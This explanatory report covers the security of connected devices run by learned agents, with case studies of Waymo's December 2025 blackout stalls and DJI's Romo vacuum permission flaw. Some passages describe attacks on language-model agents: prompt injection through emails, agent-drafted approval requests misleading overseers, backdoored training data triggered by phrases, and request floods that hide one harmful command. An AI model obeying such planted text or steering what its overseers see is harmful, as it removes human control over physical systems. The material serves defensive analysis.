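# Security When Connected Sensors Feed Machines That Decide and Act on Their Own

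## From connected sensors to machines that decide and act

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of everyday and industrial devices that sense or act and that connect to a network, from thermostats and door locks to factory pumps. For most of its history, these devices mostly sent measurements to a server, and a person read them on a screen and decided whether to act. Engineers have begun to give that job to learned software, including large language models, which reads the measurements, chooses an action and carries it out. The security of connected devices depended on the person at the screen more than most designers acknowledged, because that person could refuse an odd command or unplug a machine. Removing that person, or having them watch a hundred machines instead of one, changes what an attacker can gain and which defences still work.

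### The control loop

A thermostat is a simple example. Its thermometer is a sensor, a part that turns some fact about the world into a signal. A small circuit compares the reading with the householder's chosen temperature. If the room is too cold, the circuit closes a switch and the boiler starts. The switch and the boiler's valve are actuators, parts that change the physical world on command. As the room warms, the thermometer's reading rises and the circuit compares it again. Engineers call this repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting a control loop. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out that such a loop closes through the physical world and not inside the machine. Someone who heats the thermometer with a hair dryer can therefore turn off the boiler without touching it.

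Once a network is added, the householder can set the temperature from a phone, and the manufacturer's server stores the schedule and sends new software. The same arrangement in an office building might cover 200 separately heated zones, sensors for temperature and occupancy, and a plant room full of fans and chillers. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) notes that managers of such buildings have traditionally relied on fixed rules and manual work. A language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools or devices, could replace the rules. It would read the sensors, the weather forecast, the room bookings and the tenants' emails, and set every zone itself.

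Researchers have already used language models to control physical systems from sensor data. *ThermoLLM* (2026), a paper on heating and cooling control, describes an earlier trial in a real office building, where control by a language model cut energy use by 47.9% and dissatisfaction with comfort by 26.3% against the baseline. A trial in one building does not establish a general result, and an earlier simulation with ChatGPT in the loop saved only 16.8%. The office trial also found that giving the model thermal images of the building did not significantly improve the balance of energy and comfort. Each extra input gives attackers another way in, so an input that does not improve performance adds risk without benefit. *From Detection to Action* (2026) recounts an industrial temperature task in which several agents watched sensor readings, reasoned in natural language and adjusted actuators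 in real time. Their decisions were checked against the expected behaviour of the system.

Loops of this kind run at very different speeds. Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök (2026), in *Agentic IoT*, describe agents on the device that complete a cycle in milliseconds, agents on a nearby server that take seconds, and agents in the cloud that may take minutes or hours. The cloud agents set the goals and policies that the faster agents follow. An attacker who alters one cloud policy therefore steers many thousands of fast decisions, each of which correctly follows the altered policy.

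### The world-sized robot

The security technologist Bruce Schneier anticipated such systems in broad terms before language models were part of them. In *The Internet of Things Will Be the World's Biggest Robot*, Schneier (2016) compared sensors to eyes and ears, actuators to hands and feet, and the computing in between, most of it in the cloud, to a brain. He wrote that together they form a "world-sized robot", with no single mind or owner, which people were building without noticing. "Humans are still in the loop, but how long will that last?" he asked about armed drones. He expected autonomy to be easier to sell where the result was milder than a missile strike, which would include office ventilation.

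Schneier returned to the idea in a 2017 talk and in an interview about it, *Bruce Schneier on New Security Threats from the Internet of Things*. He said there that the same flaw in the same operating system has different consequences when it crashes a car than when it crashes a spreadsheet. Carmakers can predict how often traditional cars fail, but cars with computers can "all work fine, until one day none of them work at all". He added that cheap connected devices lack the security teams and patching that phones and computers get.

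Parts of the 2016 picture were premature. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, write that connected devices in those years sensed a great deal but rarely acted. Intelligence was in distant data centres, and responses came late or not at all. Fire sensors, for example, could detect smoke but do nothing about it. They argue that the IoT needed humans to turn data into action, while physical AI agents, their term for networked machines that perceive, reason and act, can do so without them. They credit the change to chips that run models on the device, networks with predictable delays, and generative models that can interpret a situation and plan. They also see a new problem, because models change within days or weeks while vehicles and medical devices stay in service for years or decades. The decision-making part of a machine will therefore keep changing while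 its hardware stays the same.

Their article is a design programme, and its wildfire drones with matching ground robots are a scenario. In the survey by Sevinç and colleagues, four of the 25 studies in the comparison table name a language or vision-language model as the underlying mechanism, and all four date from 2025 or 2026. The shift is recent, and few published studies document it in IoT systems so far.

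### What people used to decide

Before the office building had an agent, its manager made several security decisions a week, though hardly anyone would have put them in a security plan. She approved or refused commands, such as a contractor's request to turn off the fourth-floor ventilation. She confirmed identities, often by recognising a voice on the phone. She judged whether alarms were real, since making toast can set off a smoke detector near a kitchen. She installed fixes when a failed update would do the least damage, and noticed afterwards if the fans had stopped. If all else failed, she could switch the plant off.

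An agent that takes over the routine work also takes over these decisions, unless someone deliberately withholds them. Morabito and Tatipamula describe the consequence as a move from securing channels to securing delegated authority. Encryption can show that a command really came from the agent, but not whether the agent was entitled to give it. The manager used to make that judgment without thinking about it.

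Switching a machine off can be dangerous, and finding a safe alternative is harder than it looks. *Physical AI* notes that a balancing robot falls when it loses power and that a loaded arm may drop what it is carrying. A fallback is the simple behaviour a system adopts when it cannot trust its normal decisions. Stopping is the usual fallback, but stopping the ventilation would be a bad one in a hospital wing that depends on it.

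Engineers describe a person's role by its relation to the control loop. A human in the loop approves each action before it happens, so an agent that proposes closing the dampers must wait for approval. A human on the loop watches while the machine acts by itself, and can intervene. A human out of the loop neither approves actions nor intervenes in time to affect them, but may set the goals beforehand and read the log afterward. One agent can use all three arrangements for different decisions. It might adjust temperatures with nobody watching, shift cooling between floors under supervision, and request approval before it unlocks a door. A system designed to keep a human in the loop may not do so in practice, for example when a manager taps "approve" four hundred times a day without reading the requests.

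### When a human check works

Whether such a check can work is partly a matter of arithmetic. Time to harm is the time from a wrong decision or a false input to damage that nobody can undo. A person can prevent the damage only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to harm,

where acting includes the time that the machine needs to reach a safe state. A heating failure on a frosty night may take hours to burst a pipe, so an engineer on call is a reasonable safeguard. A motorised gate closes on an arm in about a second, and no engineer on call will help. *Physical AI* puts the same requirement on override switches, which offer little practical control if they cannot bring the system to a safe state in the time available. It also asks that the person have the authority to intervene, which a night guard may lack.

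The second condition is that requests arrive no faster than people can answer them. Suppose that one operator handles the 200 zones and needs three minutes per request, or 20 an hour. If each zone asks for help once a day, about eight requests arrive in an hour, which the operator can easily handle. If a network fault makes all 200 zones ask at the same moment, the last one waits ten hours. The average rate hides this risk because connected machines tend to have the same problem at the same time, as robotaxis did in the San Francisco blackout of 2025. The wait also counts against the time to harm, so a check that normally meets the first condition can fail it when many requests arrive at once. An attacker can cause such a surge deliberately to hide one dangerous request among 199 harmless ones.

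Third, the person must have information that the attacker does not control, because ample time and a short queue do not help her if what she sees is false. Raghavan and Schneier (2025) make this point in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, using the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed for fighter pilots. Boyd's pilots gained an advantage by completing the cycle faster than their opponents. Raghavan and Schneier write that this speed is useless once the adversary controls the sensors and actuators, and that it can be harmful because a faster loop leaves less time for verification.

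In the office building, the manager's screen shows what the sensors report. An intruder who feeds a sensor a false signal, a technique known as sensor spoofing, therefore misleads both her and the agent, and her approval adds no protection. Prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that a language model reads and the model follows it as an instruction, makes the problem worse. If the agent also drafts the request for approval, whoever planted the text may have shaped what she reads before approving. A wall thermometer with no network connection would be a cheap remedy. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) passed on a similar suggestion for control rooms, which was to wire the displays of the main process data directly to the instruments and leave the finer detail to software.

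### Why people who only monitor intervene badly

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and flight decks without considering attackers. She argued that designers see operators as unreliable and automate as much as they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automated ones.

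People are poor at monitoring automated systems. Citing vigilance studies by Norman Mackworth, Lisanne Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down figures without taking them in. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken.

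Taking over also goes badly because manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may overcorrect and set the process swinging. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Something has usually gone wrong by the time he takes the controls, so the job requires more skill than usual, and he has less than he used to. He also could not have checked the computer's decisions as it made them, because it decides faster than he does and takes more factors into account. He can only judge whether the result seems acceptable, and the owners may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

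She observed that a good controller compensates for a developing fault, so the readings stay normal until the fault can no longer be controlled. This compensation also hides an intruder who pushes the process off course slowly enough.

Bainbridge's paper is only five pages long, argues largely from other people's studies, and does not oppose automation. She cites work in which an autopilot improved performance in a complex cockpit simulator, while manual control did better on a single loop. She also thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers, so a designer can use human checks where harm takes a long time to develop. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three domains to find where the ironies she described persisted. *Physical AI* still applies her argument to factories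 with no staff on the floor, where the human work moves to exceptions, supervision and maintenance and becomes a main cost. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training that person. An owner who bought the agent to save on staff will be reluctant to pay for that training.

### Relays, airbags and anti-lock brakes

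One obvious objection is that machines have acted on their own for a long time. Protective relays disconnect faulty power lines, airbags inflate, and anti-lock brakes release and grip again before a person could react, and people are safer for it. Bainbridge herself wrote that where a failure unfolds within seconds, a plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, the plant should not be built. *Physical AI* acknowledges that feedback control is old and describes the difference from conventional automation as one of degree.

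The absence of a person is only part of the security problem. An airbag needs no person to decide when it fires because so much about it stays fixed. Engineers wrote the rule for firing it, the rule depends on a few measurements of the crash, and tampering with a sensor in one car affects only that car.

A language-model agent learns its decision rule from data instead of following one that a person wrote, so testing has to replace inspection. Even twenty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence, according to the calculation in *Physical AI*. That calculation assumes independent trials under a fixed protocol, but an attacker follows no such protocol and searches for inputs that make the agent fail.

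The attacker also has far more inputs to choose from. A deceleration reading is a number within a known range, while an email to the building's help desk can contain anything, including instructions. Raghavan and Schneier trace the weakness to the design of language models, which receive trusted instructions and untrusted text through the same channel and have no mechanism to mark which words are trusted. They think prompt injection might be unsolvable in today's models.

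A network also lets an attacker work from another country, and when devices are identical, he can reuse what he finds in one against the others. Morabito and Tatipamula recall the Mirai botnet, which turned millions of insecure cameras and video recorders into one attack platform. Identical models carry a similar risk, because a thousand copies will tend to make the same mistake whenever they receive the same input. This limits an objection from a reader of Raghavan and Schneier's essay, who argued that sound systems can come from unsound parts because shops and hospitals run dependably on undependable people. The argument holds for parts that fail independently, as people do when they make different mistakes at different times.

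The objection still holds where harm can happen faster than a person can react. An old-fashioned cut-out remains the right answer in those cases, and a building agent should have several between itself and the plant, such as a thermal fuse on each heater.

### Points of attack along the loop

An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can influence a system. In the office building, these points lie along the loop, and the update channel is an additional point of attack.

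| Point | What an attacker does there | Example in the building | Human check that may disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Feeds it a false signal | A heater beside a thermometer makes a cold zone read warm | Someone in the room feels the cold |
| Message | Forges or alters data on the way | A false report of empty floors stops the ventilation | Staff confirm who sent it |
| Model | Plants instructions in its input, or corrupts its training data | An email tells the agent to open every damper | A clerk sees that the sender has no authority |
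| Command | Issues or changes an order | A stolen login unlocks the doors | The manager approves or refuses |
| Actuator | Seizes or blocks the device | A valve stays open after an order to close | An engineer shuts it by hand |
| Update channel | Ships altered software or a new model | One release stops the fans in every building | The manager picks the hour and tries one unit first |

The rows differ in how far an attack spreads. The heater affects one zone, while a bad release reaches every customer of the same product. Some attacks also lie dormant. Raghavan and Schneier describe attackers who influence a model's training data months before deployment, then use a trigger phrase to activate the hidden behaviour. Sevinç and colleagues add attacks that hijack cooperation between agents, where a message from a compromised agent looks like one from a legitimate agent.

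Updates can do damage without an attacker. *Physical AI* warns that a new model combined with an old convention for commands can turn a useful correction into an unintended movement. It recommends trying each release on a few machines under supervision, with the previous release running alongside for comparison. The same procedure would contain a malicious release, provided that the release misbehaves during the trial rather than after it.

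Digital signatures help with messages, commands and updates by showing who sent a piece of data and whether anyone changed it on the way. They do not show whether the data is accurate or safe for a model to act on. The thermometer beside the heater sends a wrong number with a valid signature, and a tenant's genuine email can include a hostile sentence pasted in from elsewhere. Sevinç and colleagues propose an architecture in which a separate safety module checks each action the model chooses against operational limits before any device moves. Before the dampers shut, the module has to establish whether people are on the floor, using a source that the attacker does not control, but it does not need to work out why the agent chose to shut them.

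## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout: too many machines asking for help

On 20 December 2025, San Francisco had a real case of the problem facing the hypothetical office operator who receives requests from 200 heating zones at once. A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across whole districts. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, stopped at intersections or in the middle of them with their hazard lights flashing. Many were waiting for a response from remote workers, who had more requests than they could handle.

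### What the car does at a dead traffic light

A human driver who meets a dead traffic light should treat it as a four-way stop, halting and then taking turns. Waymo programmed its cars to do the same, but in some cases the car first asks Remote Assistance, a team that answers questions from the fleet, to confirm that it may cross. The car stays where it is until a worker replies. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker advises the car on the safest action but does not take control of it, and the car normally follows the advice.

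A person therefore checks a crossing only when the car is unsure about it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement published three days after the blackout, says the company added these checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on 2 March 2026. The company had more than 2,500 cars in several cities at the time of the blackout, so each assistant would have served about 36 cars if all 70 had been working at once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that company representatives declined to give the supervisors the actual ratio at the hearing.

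### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said traffic lights began to fail at about noon and reported no notable problems in the first hours. However, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes one. Dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation at 2:18 pm, and the first crew there had to spend time moving a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. At around 3 pm Waymo began to call some cars back because the power had also failed at its own facilities.

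Requests for confirmation rose well above normal at about 5 pm. Workers took longer to answer, and cars stood at dark intersections while they waited. At 5:14 pm an ambulance set out for an address near Natoma and 7th Streets, but a disabled Waymo car on the way delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. At 5:32 pm firefighters left for a building fire near Grant Avenue, and the city sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. A Waymo car still blocked one of the fire units, and 21 minutes after the message a dispatcher was still on hold with the company.

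Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire truck at 5:46 pm, according to messages obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle, whose account Mass Transit carried in *CA: Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The city still received most of its reports of trouble between 6 and 8 pm, because refusing new passengers does not clear cars already stopped in intersections.

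Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo logged as needing outside help. That is about two stops per car, though SFCTA's account counts them as more than 1,500 separate stalled robotaxis. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, at least 63, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo first claimed that the stoppage data were confidential, then published the totals three weeks later.

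Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one for every four crossings, so the cars handled most dark signals without a long stop. Waymo attributes some of the long stops to ordinary congestion and the rest to a backlog caused by a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests.

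Calls to 911 rose about 40% above the daily average, but the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. The city's transport agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes many more went unrecorded because its staff were busy. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes.

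Milder delays were already routine. Fast Company magazine examined city records and found that calls to Waymo to clear a stalled car had averaged about 20 minutes since 2024 (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*).

### How the backlog grows

Such a system can become overloaded quickly, as an example with assumed numbers shows. Suppose 20 remote workers serve 800 cars and each worker answers two requests a minute, for a total of 40. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, so about 13 arrive a minute and the workers are idle two-thirds of the time.

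In a blackout, the cars keep reaching traffic lights that are out, and each car now asks for help every ten minutes. Together they send 80 requests a minute, twice as many as the workers can answer, so the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new request will wait ten minutes for an answer.

This calculation exaggerates the early growth, because a waiting car does not send further requests. Allowing for that, about 250 cars are waiting after the first ten minutes. The backlog levels off when the cars still driving send only as many requests as the workers can clear:

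cars waiting = cars in the fleet − (requests cleared per minute × minutes of driving between requests)

With the assumed numbers, this gives 800 − (40 × 10) = 400, so half the fleet is stopped in the road at any time, even though every worker is constantly busy. Doubling the staff would remove the backlog, as would halving how often each car asks for help. If the company adds cars without adding workers, each extra car adds one to the backlog. On an ordinary day the formula gives a negative number, which means no lasting backlog forms.

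Real queues can be worse than the one in this example. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who writes on automated driving, noticed that some robotaxis in the pictures from that night were blocking other robotaxis. An answer is wasted on a car that has another stalled car in front of it. If a quarter of the answers in the example were wasted, the workers would clear only 30 requests a minute, and 500 cars would be waiting. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith also suspected that requests were poorly sorted, a weakness he had observed elsewhere in the industry. In the example, a worker becomes free every second and a half, so a car blocking an ambulance could get an answer almost at once if it went to the front of the queue. Waymo told the supervisors in March that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems.

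The actual evening was milder than the example, since 1,593 long stops over eleven hours average fewer than three a minute. But the stops were certainly not spread evenly, and a few badly placed cars delayed an ambulance and two fire crews.

### What an attacker could learn from it

Nobody attacked Waymo on 20 December, but a shared trigger overwhelmed the people its cars relied on, and an attacker could deliberately look for such a trigger. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, someone floods a server with junk requests until it cannot answer real ones. Here every request was genuine, so filters against forged traffic would have let them all through. An attacker could cause the same overload without breaking into a car, by creating a condition that makes hundreds of cars request help at the same time.

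In 2023 activists in California deliberately immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists this episode beside the blackout as an example of immobilisation. The activists had to place a cone on each car they wanted to stop, whereas the dark traffic lights affected cars across the whole district at once.

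The blackout also weakened most of the backups that should have helped with the overload. The surge slowed Waymo's responses to its first-responder hotline as well as to its cars. The depots where the cars should have returned had lost power. Dispatchers who might have pressed Waymo for a response had over a thousand more emergency calls than on an average day. Smith also raised the possibility of a mobile network failure, which would have cut the cars off from remote advice altogether. A safeguard that looks independent may fail along with the system it protects, and an attacker benefits from that even without planning it.

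### When stopping is the hazard

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, told the Associated Press that these cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure. He blamed the episode on an "operational management failure" rather than on the cars' software, because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He thought it should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began.

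The cars' fallback of stopping was nevertheless part of the problem. Stopping protects the passenger and anyone in front of the car, but it can harm people several streets away. The patient waiting for the ambulance may have had only minutes before coming to harm, and the wait in the queue alone could take that long. Stalled Waymo cars blocked city buses or trams in seven recorded incidents and held one of them up for 41 minutes.

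Smith has argued for four years that SAE J3016, the industry's standard on driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. The standard uses "minimal risk condition" for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot complete its trip. If a car simply pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he writes, it arguably belongs in level 3 rather than level 4. Level 4 systems must manage their own fallback, while level 3 systems need a person ready to take over, and a robotaxi has no such person on board.

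Pulling over to the kerb is better, and Waymo told its cars to do this after suspending service. But a car in an intersection must first drive out of it, which is the manoeuvre it was unsure about. Runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor takes over from a complex controller, has the same problem because the monitor also needs a safe action to switch to.

Firefighters have a slower way to clear the road. They first try to direct the car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release control so that a firefighter can drive it away, but this takes the firefighter from the fire.

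### More freedom for the cars or more people behind them

Waymo's main remedy is to make its cars request remote help less often. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context at a dark signal. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the supervisors that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also set up internal alerts for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, so that managers can act sooner. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks this is the right direction. He said the cars could have avoided the jams if they had been free to cross without the extra check.

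The 7,000 crossings give Riggs some support, but Waymo's figure combines crossings that a worker confirmed with those that the car made alone, so it cannot show how safely the cars cross dark intersections without help. Waymo also told the supervisors that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries in San Francisco than human drivers. That company figure covers all driving, so it might not reveal a small risk at each dark signal.

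Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University and formerly advised the federal road safety regulator, wants more human capacity to support robotaxis. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), a Reuters analysis, she calls on the federal government to regulate remote operations and require backup operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman says in the same article that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand some proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

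Both approaches would have shortened the December queue, but they handle unexpected problems differently. Waymo's update deals with dead traffic lights. An earthquake would add rubble, broken roads and perhaps gas fires, and the cars would again ask for help with problems nobody had programmed them to handle. Spare workers would help with those requests, as would taking cars off the road early. Cummings and Koopman have the stronger case on this point, although a backup centre is useless if the cars cannot connect to it. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected to relying on operators in the Philippines during a local emergency, but their distance is an advantage for redundancy because a disaster in San Francisco would not damage their office.

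The remedy also creates a new security risk, because anyone who can mark a region as blacked out can change how every Waymo car there handles uncertain situations. The company needs to control who can do this as carefully as it controls any other command to the fleet.

### Fireworks and floods in 2026

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio and Crissy Field after the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of charge while idling, and tow trucks had to remove them, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, which lists no injuries. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, wrote that the dead cars blocked traffic for hours. Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to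 the congestion. Waiting had been a poor fallback in December, and in July it also drained some cars' batteries, after which those cars could not act on a worker's advice, however quickly it came.

In November, heavy rain flooded parts of the city, including two lanes of Oak Street beside Golden Gate Park's Panhandle, and several Waymo cars stalled in traffic. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) cites a local report of water up to three feet deep in places. Human drivers get stuck in floods too, and a few stalled cars matter less than 1,593 stops. Still, neither incident began with dark traffic lights, the condition the December update addressed.

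The fleet has since grown, to more than 4,000 cars according to the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, summarising a later Fast Company investigation. GSMinfo also reports that San Francisco now uses geofences, electronic boundaries on a map, to keep robotaxis away from large events.

### California's new rules

The city cannot regulate Waymo, because California reserves that power for two state agencies. One of them, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that partly carry out AB 1777, a 2024 law. Under these rules, described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can order robotaxis out of an area with an electronic geofence, and the company must direct its cars to leave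 within two minutes. Remote drivers and remote assistants must meet qualification and training standards. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed, whereas under its earlier rules it could only suspend or withdraw a permit.

Some provisions took effect immediately, and others are being phased in. The emergency-response provisions have been in force since 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Three days after that date, the cars ran out of charge near the Presidio.

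These rules deal more directly with the hotline than with the queue of cars waiting for help. The DMV's announcement gives no minimum number of assistants per car and no deadline for answering a car's request. A car that waits ten minutes for advice may be unable to obey an order to leave within two minutes.

The new reporting requirement has a related gap. Companies must report each "immobilisation", a stop in a live lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or a person drives it, on the spot or remotely. A car that waits for advice and then drives on does not count, so more than 96% of the long stops in December would go unreported to the DMV, including those in which a car blocked an intersection until a worker answered. The other agency, the Public Utilities Commission, collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo still claims confidentiality for its quarterly figures.

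San Francisco has asked the California Public Utilities Commission to require emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them. The Commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), dated 4 September, instead covers exemptions, the reinstatement of permits, service areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles. The proposal has no legal effect until the commissioners approve it, and they could vote no earlier than 8 October 2026. The wider proceeding remains open, so the Commission could still take up the city's request.

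## Home agents and robot vacuums: who may give a machine an order

Most machines in a home act without waiting for a person's permission, unlike Waymo's cars, which stood still in San Francisco because the people who had to give permission were busy. A lamp, a lock or a robot vacuum carries out an order as soon as it arrives through the expected channel, even if the owner is at work or asleep. The system therefore has to check who sent the order and whether that sender may give it. In February 2026 a man in Barcelona found that DJI, the Chinese drone maker, had failed to check permissions on the servers behind its robot vacuums. Two months later, researchers at Imperial College London presented a test of a home in which language-model agents send the orders. That home also lacked a permission check.

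### How MQTT carries messages

Both systems use MQTT, a messaging protocol from 1999 that many connected devices share. It suits devices with little computing power and poor network connections. The devices communicate through a central server, called the broker, and label every message with a topic. A vacuum in home 17 might publish its battery level under the topic `homes/17/vacuum/status`, and the broker passes a copy to every program that has subscribed to that topic. Orders travel the same way. The owner's phone publishes "start" under `homes/17/vacuum/orders`, and the vacuum, which subscribes to that topic, begins to clean.

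A device can send messages without identifying the recipients, so a household can add a wall display that shows the vacuum's battery level without changing anything on the vacuum. For the same reason, neither the vacuum nor its owner can detect an extra recipient.

Subscribers can also use wildcards. The pattern `homes/17/#` matches every topic for home 17, and `#` alone matches every topic on the broker. An engineer looking for a fault across a whole fleet might need `#` alone, but a customer never does.

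### Proving identity and having permission

Authentication is checking who someone is, and authorisation is deciding what they may do. A hotel does both when the clerk checks a guest's passport and then hands over a card that opens one room. If the card opened every room, checking passports more carefully would not keep guests out of each other's rooms.

In MQTT, the broker is the obvious place for both checks. *MQTT-TLS Profile of ACE* (2023), an internet standard from the IETF, describes how a client can show the broker a token that limits the topics on which it may publish or subscribe. Under another standard, oneM2M's *7.2 Authorization*, the broker verifies the sender's credential, and the receiver of a request checks whether that sender is allowed to make it. A vacuum that runs this second check could reject a stranger's order even if the broker were misconfigured. The check would not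 protect the vacuum's floor plans, because the broker sends those to subscribers.

DJI has had trouble with both kinds of check. In an earlier case, Check Point Research found a flaw in how the company identified its users. An attacker who obtained a certain cookie, a piece of data that a website stores in the browser, could take over someone else's account. The 2026 case did not require posing as another customer.

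The system must also block orders left behind by users who have lost permission. In 2019 a security research group warned the MQTT committee of OASIS, the organisation that maintains the protocol, that a client could still publish after losing its rights. It could do this by leaving a retained message, which the broker keeps and delivers to later subscribers, or a "will", which the broker publishes when the client's connection fails. A departing lodger could leave an order to unlock the door, and the broker would deliver it after the landlord had cancelled the lodger's access.

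### One login and 7,000 vacuums

The technology site The Verge first reported the poor security of DJI's Romo vacuum on 14 February 2026, in an article by Sean Hollister that Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reproduces. Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday rental company, wanted to drive his new Romo with a PlayStation controller. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to work out how DJI's app communicated with DJI's servers and to write his own app.

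His app needed the token that proved to DJI's servers that he owned his vacuum, so he extracted it from his own device. The broker accepted the valid token, but then let him subscribe to everyone else's topics too. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

Azdoufal demonstrated this to Hollister on Tuesday 10 February. Within nine minutes, his laptop had listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 of their messages. Every three seconds, the vacuums sent their serial numbers, the rooms they were cleaning and the obstacles they had encountered. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers and brought the total to more than 10,000 devices, but the report doesn't show that he could switch the power stations on or off.

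Hollister at first wondered whether the AI had invented the robots, so he asked a colleague who had just reviewed a Romo for its serial number. With that 14-digit number, Azdoufal could see from another country that the vacuum was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left. Within minutes, he also had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

The evidence that an outsider could drive the vacuums and use their cameras is weaker than the headlines suggested. Azdoufal said he could drive them and see and hear through them, and that he had tried this with a friend. DJI had restricted that access before the demonstration, and he could not drive the colleague's vacuum or use its camera or microphone. Hollister did see Azdoufal open the camera feed on his own vacuum without its security PIN. Sims, in *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices*,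 wrote that the 14-digit code bypassed the PIN on any vacuum, which goes further than what Hollister saw.

Even without the cameras, a burglar could have learned each home's layout from the messages and its rough location from the vacuum's internet address. An intruder who can also steer the machine can frighten people. According to The Verge, hackers in 2024 used Ecovacs robot vacuums to chase pets and shout racist slurs.

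No person could have noticed any of this. The owners saw their vacuums cleaning normally, and DJI's encryption worked as designed. TLS, the encryption that also protects web pages, keeps outsiders from reading data travelling between a vacuum and the server. DroneXL (2026), a trade site that covers DJI, called the company's assurances about TLS true but irrelevant, because Azdoufal was a legitimate user at the other end of an encrypted connection. An automatic limit on how many homes one customer account could follow would have stopped him, whatever his intentions.

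Schneier (2026), in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum*, commented only that the IoT "is horribly insecure, but we already knew that". The newer element was the coding agent, which helped Azdoufal build a working client for an undocumented system, though he says he is not a security professional. Makers of cheap devices have often benefited because few people would bother to do that work, and they can no longer count on that.

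### DJI's account and its repairs

DJI says it found the flaw during an internal review in late January. It called the cause "a backend permission validation issue" and released a first patch on 8 February, but the patch did not reach every server. On 10 February, about half an hour before the demonstration, the company told The Verge that it had resolved the problem the previous week. It completed a second update that day, and by the next morning Azdoufal's scanner could no longer reach any vacuums, including his own. Owners did not have to install anything, because the fault was in DJI's backend.

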